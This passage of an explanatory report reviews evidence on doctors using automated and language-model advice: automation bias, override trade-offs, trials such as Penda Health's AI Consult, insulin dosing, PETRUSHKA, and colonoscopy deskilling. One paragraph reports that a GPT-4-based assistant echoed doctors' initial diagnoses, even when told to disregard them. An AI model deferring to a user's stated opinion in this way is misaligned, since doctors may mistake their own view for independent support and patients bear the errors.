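A doctor can fail the override condition by correcting too few errors or by spoiling too much good advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, lowers *c*. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, raises *s*.

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested automation bias in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

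Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores cover all six cases but only three recommendations were wrong, so the drop in performance on those three was probably about twice the average drop.

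The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that wrong advice can be worse. In its simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below what participants achieved without any. Junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often. Juniors seem to accept more advice, whether right or wrong, which may also explain why Liu and colleagues found larger gains among them.

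Doctors do not always copy the advice they are given. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. It found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the specialists were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but the trial did not include planted errors to test whether they would catch them.

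Research on algorithm aversion started outside medicine. As *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) recounts, Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it was demonstrably better than human judgement. In 2019, however, Logg and colleagues found people who preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and called this preference algorithm appreciation.

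Doctors also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested AI for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The examiners made more correct decisions with the AI's help but still disregarded its correct indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were more likely than others to change to a wrong answer, and they remained more confident whether or not the AI was right. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as a possible explanation, but disagreement about a difficult image could produce the same result.

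A cleaner test compares advice from a machine with advice from a person. In two experiments reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate advice when it came from AI, and in one experiment they also agreed with it less on difficult questions. The researchers' model of the response times suggests that people demand more evidence before accepting or rejecting a machine's advice, which seems more like caution than hostility.

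Telling doctors to be more sceptical reduces automation bias, but it can also make them reject more good recommendations. Suppose software is right for 98 patients in 100, and a warning leads a doctor to catch both errors instead of one. If the warning also makes her reject four more correct recommendations, she makes three more mistakes overall. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, half of the altered group's advice was wrong, a much higher error rate than hospitals should accept. Scepticism carried less risk there because there was only one correct recommendation for every wrong one.

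The power to override may make doctors more willing to use the software, a benefit not counted in the arithmetic. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites research by Dietvorst's group in which even slight control over an imperfect algorithm made people less averse to it. If doctors would ignore software they couldn't correct, the 88 patients treated correctly should be compared with the number doctors would treat correctly alone, and 88 might be a clear improvement.

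### Can doctors learn when to trust the software?

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments in Vaccaro's meta-analysis were unfair to people. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 decisions and no practice. Participants never found out which of their answers were right, so they could not learn when the AI was reliable.

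A re-analysis of all 74 papers found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers. When participants had this feedback, the person and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and when they didn't, the combination did 0.17 worse. Both figures are compatible with no effect.

The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though this could still be chance. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps people only if they can check whether the AI was right. This is plausible, but no experiment in the set randomly assigned feedback to only some participants, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

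*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which feedback did not protect doctors from misleading AI advice. The experiments involved 223 doctors in total, recruited online. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient had recovered.

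In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The labels marking some patients as highly sensitive were also wrong, but the doctors noticed neither problem. They gave the drug to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the correct answer was 0.

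Their own treatment choices had hidden the evidence. A doctor who treated 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients saw about 16 of them recover, which made the drug look effective. Only 7 untreated patients remained for comparison, and about 5 of them recovered too, roughly the same proportion. Berger's studies mostly concern questions with a correct answer that someone can reveal, and it is much harder to learn from feedback about treatment.

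Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been reasonable to trust the labels, because they knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had tested the AI. This is a better defence of their prescribing than of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

### Explanations, confidence and the order of opinions

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations have, on average, made no difference to how well people and AI do together, even though a doctor who knows why the software recommends a drug might be expected to spot a bad reason. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent reason is persuasive whether or not it is true, and checking it takes time that a busy doctor may not have.

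Offering more choice may not help either. In the sepsis experiment, some doctors saw two or three options, and others saw a list of treatments to avoid. The researchers expected both formats to protect independent thinking. Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose a best-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who saw the options and 42.9% for those who saw the list. Only the difference between the list and the single recommendation was statistically significant. Some doctors were frustrated by conflicting options with similar confidence.

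Showing the AI's confidence made no difference on average in the older experiments, but a newer trial is more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

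The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families, not ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer, so the doctors in effect received a second opinion on the advice. That is probably why it helped, because a model may be just as confident when it is wrong. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and its advice was wrong far more often than a usable product's would be. With software that is seldom wrong, many of the red lights would be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

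In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors do better if they give their own opinion before seeing the AI's, as many people expect. The trial used 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases. Those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the AI's answer. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

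Liu and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output. A doctor who has written down an answer may be reluctant to change it, like the weather forecasters who moved only 20% of the way towards the computer's guidance. Judging first therefore protects doctors from bad advice but also makes them miss some good advice, and they miss more of it as the software improves.

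The order can also bias the software. In a sample of cases from Everett's trial, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, but 3% of the time when it had not. This sometimes happened even when the AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's opinion. A doctor who types "I think this is a clot, do you agree?" may get her own opinion back and mistake it for independent support. Whatever order a hospital chooses, the software should produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

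### Combining judgements by rule

A hospital could also collect the doctor's and the software's judgements separately and combine them by a fixed formula. Berger and colleagues note that this often outperforms both people and AI, unlike advice that a person is free to accept or reject. A study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development pooled diagnoses from doctors and five language models, and the mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or models alone. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from analytica-world, attributes this to the different mistakes that people and models make. The study covered more than 2,100 cases and 40,000 diagnoses, according to ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses*.

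For the woman with chest pain, the doctor's estimate of 30% and the software's 12% average to 21%, just above her original treatment threshold of 20%. If the software's estimate counts twice because it has the better record, the result is 18% and she should not have the drug. A hospital can set these weights sensibly only if it has recorded both estimates for many earlier patients and checked which of them had a clot.

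Pooling works for probabilities and lists of diagnoses, but nobody can average an operation with a decision to wait. For treatments, a hospital could limit overrides to situations in which its doctors have a good record of correcting the software, such as when they know something that is missing from the patient's notes. If this limit let the doctor with 90% accurate software keep five of her six corrections but make only one of her eight mistakes, 94 patients in 100 would get the right treatment, more than with the software alone or with unrestricted overrides. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had divided a task between people and AI in advance. Their combined result was positive but could be due to chance, so it remains unclear whether anyone can identify the right situations for overrides well enough in practice.

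## Do patients do better when doctors get automated advice?

The override arithmetic was based on how many patients got the right treatment, but the right treatment doesn't always make a difference, since many patients recover despite a poor plan and some get worse despite a good one. Researchers therefore separate process measures, which record what clinicians did, from outcomes, which record how patients fared. Whether a clinician prescribed the drug a guideline recommends is a process measure, and whether the patient had a stroke is an outcome.

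Advice helps a patient only if it appears in time and the doctor reads it, accepts it and acts on it. The new treatment must also work better than the old one would have. Suppose software spots a mistake in the treatment plans for 100 patients. The warning appears in time for 90 of them, and doctors read it for 60, agree with it for 40 and change the treatment for 35. If 30 of those 35 would have recovered anyway, five patients are better off. Researchers who checked prescriptions would count 35 improvements, while researchers who followed the patients would count five.

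### Alerts and reminders

Most of the older trials tested alerts and reminders, which clinicians often didn't use. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found 55 studies that recorded how often clinicians used such software when they had the chance. On average, they used it 34.2% of the time. Another 388 studies would have qualified but did not report use. If one of those found no benefit, readers can't tell whether the advice was poor or clinicians didn't use it.

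Doctors also reject a large share of the alerts they do see. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. Experts who checked the overrides often agreed with them. Most overrides of allergy alerts were reasonable, for example because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. Overrides were less often appropriate for alerts about kidney function and about drugs for older people. All five studies that looked for injuries found more after inappropriate overrides.

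Doctors are right to ignore many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts from 2019 and 2020 and found only 28 clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher overall. Still, a doctor who dismisses nearly 13 irrelevant alerts for every relevant one may start dismissing them all out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* also describes this danger.

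*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials with more than 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the typical comparison group 39.4% received it, so even with the software more than half of patients did not receive the recommended care.

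Only 30 of the trials reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure target or had a bleed. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and in a quarter of the trials the results were at least 0.7 points worse with the software. In trials that measured blood pressure itself, the lower reading fell by a median of 1 mmHg and the upper reading rose by 1 mmHg.

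We should expect a small effect on care to have a small effect on outcomes. Suppose the recommended drug is excellent and prevents one heart attack for every 20 people who take it. If 5.8 more patients in every 100 take it, that prevents about 0.3 heart attacks per 100 patients (5.8/20). To improve outcomes much more, software has to change many more decisions or change the few that matter most.

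Results varied widely between trials. In the best quarter, the share of patients who received recommended care rose by 10 to 62 percentage points, and Kwan and colleagues could explain little of the variation. All of this research predates large language models, which can comment on any part of a patient's care, while the earlier systems covered only the few situations for which someone had written a rule.

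### AI Consult in Nairobi

The most thorough test of whether a language model helps patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure, usually without a specialist to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic record. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, since surpassed by newer models, to check notes as the clinician types them, and then shows a coloured signal. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice the clinician may open, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge but can reject.

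In early 2025, Penda gave the AI Consult tool to about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

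In absolute terms, the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Together, the two figures imply that graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 4.3% of those treated without AI and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, and about six in ten patients didn't answer the call. But nearly everyone who answered felt better, even though graders found errors in about half of all visits, so most of those errors can't have made much difference in the short run.

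Patients' own reports are also a weak measure because satisfaction may not reflect the quality of care. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Perhaps people who leave with antibiotics feel properly treated, even when the antibiotics are useless. A tool that stopped such prescriptions could therefore improve care but leave patients less satisfied.

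Showing clinicians the advice wasn't enough to get them to act on it. In the first month, about as many visits ended with an unresolved red warning in the AI group as in the other group, where the software recorded its warnings without showing them. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached its clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues at resolving red warnings. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% with AI and stayed at about 40% without it. The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this later period, so it reflects the coaching and rankings as well as the software.

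Two deaths show how much can depend on whether a warning appears and the clinician sees it. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, who could not see the red warnings AI Consult had recorded. An infant with fever and low oxygen died after a visit in the AI group. The software had recommended oxygen, but red warnings did not appear reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

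OpenAI paid for this study, and some of its employees co-wrote it. Graders agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, though this wouldn't favour either group. AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write longer notes. This might have favoured the clinicians who used it, because graders saw only the notes. A clinician who had always told patients to come back if the fever lasted, and now wrote it down, would appear to have improved.

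### The randomised trial

A trial at Penda's 16 clinics began four days after the earlier study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital transfer, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which patients' clinicians had used AI.

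Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). However, these raw percentages are hard to compare because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic they saw 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. A large harm is unlikely, and a modest benefit is still possible, which would be well worth having at four cents a patient.

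The same physicians also graded notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with AI, and the ratings for diagnosis improved by about as much. This time, the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to say which treatments improved. Among feverish patients whose antibiotic treatment the researchers checked, 42% were treated correctly with AI and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found no clear improvement in the treatment of high blood pressure or malaria. These groups were small, and AI Consult may have helped with other conditions. But fuller notes may also explain some of the better grades for treatment.

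The panel reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified 28.4% of the time. Unlike the clinicians who received the drug alerts, those in Nairobi seem to have been overriding advice that was usually right.

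### How plans can improve when outcomes don't

Even if the treatment plans were better, the trial could easily have missed the benefit to patients. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients fail treatment, that treatment errors cause half of those failures, and that AI prevents 13% of the errors. AI would then prevent 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients, or about six in a group of 4,700. With about 94 failures expected in each group, chance alone would make the groups differ by more than 13 failures about a third of the time, so the trial could not distinguish a difference of six from chance.

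The researchers had planned for a far larger effect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. One of them, Bilal Mateen, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Much of what the clinics treat also gets better by itself, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A patient with a cold recovers whether the clinician prescribes rest or a useless antibiotic. The antibiotic may encourage resistant bacteria, but the harm from that comes later and falls mostly on other people. Fourteen days is also too short to show some of the largest benefits. If AI Consult leads a clinician to notice high blood pressure in a woman of 45, she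 may avoid a stroke at 60.

The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the earlier study found the clearest effects after managers pressed clinicians to use the tool. Because the trial started so soon after that study in the same network, some clinicians in the comparison group may recently have used AI Consult and kept habits they learned from it. Penda's standards were also already fairly high. Any of these factors would shrink the difference between the groups, but none is evidence that patients benefited.

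### Software that proposes the dose

AI Consult mostly comments on a clinician's plan. Other software proposes the treatment itself, and trials of software that recommends insulin doses have had clearer results. People with diabetes need enough insulin to keep their blood glucose down, but too much can make it dangerously low. The right dose varies from person to person and from week to week.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested insulin-dosing software on 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals. For about half of them, the software proposed doses for the next 24 hours, and a doctor confirmed or changed them on the morning round. Senior diabetes specialists chose the doses for the rest. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the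 specialists. The software's true effect could be anywhere from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8 points better, which met the researchers' standard for being no worse than the specialists. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, whose doses are often the hardest to get right.

An earlier, longer trial had a similar result. Nimri and colleagues reported in 2020 that software was no worse than physicians at adjusting insulin pumps for people aged 10 to 21 over six months, according to *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*.

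Other trials gave dosing advice directly to people with type 1 diabetes who inject their own insulin. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* describes a 12-week trial in 84 adults that measured HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. An app that updated its advice every week lowered HbA1c by 0.4 percentage points more than a calculator that never adapted. But dosing advice made no significant difference in a trial by Bisio and colleagues, which is summarised in *Utility and precision evidence of technology*.

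Another adaptive calculator, ABC4D, also did no better than an ordinary one. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, people accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's recommended meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. They may have distrusted good advice or rightly changed poor advice, and we can't tell which from the trial. But the trial was unlikely to show ABC4D's full effect when people rejected about a fifth of its doses.

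Glucose is a better measure than a grader's opinion of a treatment plan because it is measured in the patient, and high glucose damages the eyes and kidneys over the years. Most patients care more about keeping their sight than about their glucose level, but none of these trials lasted long enough to measure vision loss.

### Choosing an antidepressant

The PETRUSHKA trial measured an outcome closer to what patients notice. Many people with depression stop taking their first antidepressant within weeks, often because of side effects. The PETRUSHKA tool uses a patient's history and symptoms to predict how well different antidepressants will work, and the patient also says which side effects they most want to avoid. *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, April 2026) reports the trial, which randomly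 assigned 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care.

By eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking the drug, compared with 27% in usual care, but their symptoms were no better than those of the usual-care group. At 24 weeks, they averaged 7.1 on a depression scale from 0 to 27, where higher is worse, and the usual-care group averaged 9.2. Only about half of the patients supplied the 24-week score, so the comparison could mislead if people who felt worse dropped out more often in one group than in the other. Patients also knew whether the tool had helped to choose their drug, and some may have kept taking it because they believed it suited them.

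Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports a clear advantage for the tool in primary care and none among psychiatrists' patients. In it, the psychiatrist Gregory Simon suggests that psychiatrists already know the drugs well enough to choose without help. This is plausible, but the trial provides almost no evidence for it because, by the published figures, only 33 patients were treated outside primary care, far too few to show whether the tool helped them.

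It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from prediction. In ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation*, Cipriani says that isolating the effect of asking patients about their preferences would take a larger trial with a different design. If most of the benefit came from asking, a doctor with a list of side effects and ten spare minutes might do as well as the software. The software would still be useful, because many doctors don't have the time or don't think to ask.

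### Giving a probability or a recommendation

Two studies at a hospital in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, provide the best evidence on whether software should give doctors a bare probability or a recommendation. Anaesthetists there used the same model to predict nausea after surgery in both ways. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes both studies.

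In a randomised trial with 79 anaesthetists and more than 12,000 patients, half of the anaesthetists saw each patient's probability of nausea on a screen throughout the operation, with no advice about what to do. They gave more anti-sickness drugs than their colleagues did, but their patients had nausea just as often.

The hospital then began showing a recommended number of drugs alongside the probability. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compares 1,483 patients treated before and after this change. Anaesthetists gave patients at higher risk an average of 0.5 more anti-sickness drugs. The odds of nausea fell by 40%, and by 55% for high-risk patients.

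This second study was not randomised, so something other than the software may have caused the improvement. For example, 34 of its 42 senior anaesthetists had taken part in the first trial and knew its results, which might have persuaded them to prescribe more. But the improvement was greatest where the software recommended the most drugs, as one would expect if the recommendations caused it.

Kappen and colleagues suggest that a bare probability is hard to use. An anaesthetist who sees a 60% risk of nausea has to work out what it implies while watching an unconscious patient's heart and breathing, and nausea is seldom her main concern. Consistent with this, Kwan's review found that systems had larger effects when they let doctors order the recommended treatment on the spot, or when they asked doctors to give a reason for refusing it.

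A recommendation saves the doctor work because it has a treatment threshold built in, but that threshold may not suit the patient. If the software had no record that the woman with chest pain had bled before, it would wrongly recommend the anticoagulant at a 30% chance of a clot. A doctor shown only the 30% would have to consider the bleeding before deciding. Recommendations therefore suit decisions in which most patients would want the same thing. Nearly everyone wants to avoid vomiting after an operation, for example, though anti-sickness drugs have side effects, and the Utrecht researchers acknowledged that preventing more nausea would mean giving more drugs.

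### Where the benefit is clearest

The evidence that patients benefit is best for insulin dosing, though some trials found no benefit. It is promising for nausea and antidepressants. Insulin dosing has a target that a sensor can measure, and the effect of a dose shows within hours, so the software can correct a mistake by the next day. The choice is also narrow, since once a doctor has decided to use insulin, the main question is how much. Nausea is similar, with a result within a day or so and only a few drugs to choose from. Antidepressants fit less well because they take weeks to work. AI Consult is used for whatever problems patients bring to the clinic, and often nobody learns whether its advice was right.

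These features make software more likely to help, but they also make its benefits easier to detect. A tool that prevented one stroke in every 200 patients over 15 years would do more good than one that kept glucose in range for an extra half hour a day, but a two-week trial wouldn't detect the prevented strokes. So the weaker evidence for general advice doesn't show that it is less valuable. For now, though, a hospital buying a tool that gives general advice is relying on graders' opinions.

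In the insulin trials, the doctors in Shanghai accepted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations, so the good results came almost entirely from the software. Nobody knows whether the eight changes helped, so it is unclear whether the doctors' daily check was worth the time. It would have been if even one change prevented a dangerous overdose.

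## Does automated advice weaken doctors' skills?

A doctor who confirms nearly every dose the software proposes, as the doctors in Shanghai did, gets little practice choosing doses. After some years, she may no longer be able to tell which few need changing. In 1977, Leonard Snellman worried that the same thing could happen to weather forecasters.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three risks, which it credits to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is losing a skill by relying on a tool to do the work, as when a specialist who once set insulin doses well no longer can. Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill during training, as when a junior doctor never learns to set doses because the software always did it. Mis-skilling is learning the tool's errors. If software regularly recommends too much insulin for elderly patients, a doctor may come to see those doses as normal and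 prescribe them even without the software.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

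In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

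This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but a larger share were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

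The drop was also larger at the centres that had started with the highest rates; at one, the rate fell by about 12 percentage points from 39.7%. A few unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nobody's skill changes, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other researchers' published objections, including that doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths, as before. A real loss of skill would probably have reduced detection of these too, unless they are so conspicuous that even a distracted doctor notices them.

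Examinations with the AI switched on found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. A change in the patients or the workload seems more likely to explain this than doctors becoming so much worse that the software could not make up for it, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades.

### Later studies of the same skill

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before they used AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the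 six finished with a higher share than they started with, and three with a lower one.

After the tool was removed, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher. Budzyń's best estimate, a 31% reduction, is below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. A smaller loss is still possible. The tool also had no measurable benefit for these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

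Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish result might reflect a habit of looking less actively that wears off once doctors stop using the tool. If so, hospitals should worry more about short software outages than about a permanent loss of skill.

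*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), a Japanese study, counts against that explanation. The hospital had the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors also kept switching between working with and without it. Across 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. But doctors usually improve over three years anyway, which could have hidden a modest loss.

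These studies suggest that deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but do not prove it. They also provide little evidence about choosing treatment. Spotting a polyp depends mostly on attention, which can lapse within weeks, whereas choosing a drug for a patient with kidney failure depends on knowledge, which probably fades more slowly and takes longer to rebuild.

### Learning with the tool

Doctors who train with AI may never develop some skills. This "never-skilling" may be a bigger danger than deskilling, because a trainee has no earlier ability to fall back on. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that AI could be a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until they have to work without it.

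The small amount of direct evidence from colonoscopy doesn't support this. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training were done without AI. The doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have looked for about a minute longer, perhaps because they had learned from the alerts to be thorough. The study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. In the Norwegian trial, the polyp detection rate of the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool. After its removal, they did no better than at the start once the researchers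 had adjusted for differences between patients.

Experiments outside medicine are more worrying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved their work, but once it was removed they did worse and gave up more often. Medical trainees have supervisors and years of practice, so the effect on them could be much smaller.

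The effect on doctors' skills probably depends on the kind of help. Colonoscopy software marks a spot, and the trainee still has to decide what it is and deal with it. A language model that drafts a whole treatment plan can leave the trainee nothing to work out, which makes it more like the help in Liu's experiments.

Researchers have studied mis-skilling the least, but one experiment described earlier comes close to testing it. Vinas and colleagues found that an AI's meaningless labels led doctors to believe that a useless drug worked. A doctor who carried such a belief over to later patients would keep making the AI's mistake even after they stopped using it.

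### First drafts in Nairobi

The closest evidence on treatment choice comes from Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, and it suggests that clinicians can learn from automated advice. Korom and colleagues looked at the first signal AI Consult gave on each part of a clinician's notes, before the clinician could respond. Among clinicians who saw the signals, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. In the comparison group, where the tool recorded warnings without showing them, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. The share of first treatment drafts that drew a red warning also fell, by about 10 to 15 percentage points.

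The improvement can't simply reflect a more lenient standard, because the same tool assessed both groups. Earlier advice in the same visit might explain some of the improvement in treatment, since a clinician who has just corrected a diagnosis is more likely to choose the right drug. But first drafts of the patient's history, which clinicians wrote near the start of the visit, also improved.

What the clinicians learned is less certain. AI Consult assessed their work, so they may partly have learned to write notes that avoided its warnings, such as the red one for missing vital signs. Recording a patient's pulse and temperature is good practice, but it doesn't show that the clinician has become better at choosing antibiotics. Penda's coaching and rankings may also have contributed. The clinicians still had the tool at the end, so the study can't show how they would have managed without it.

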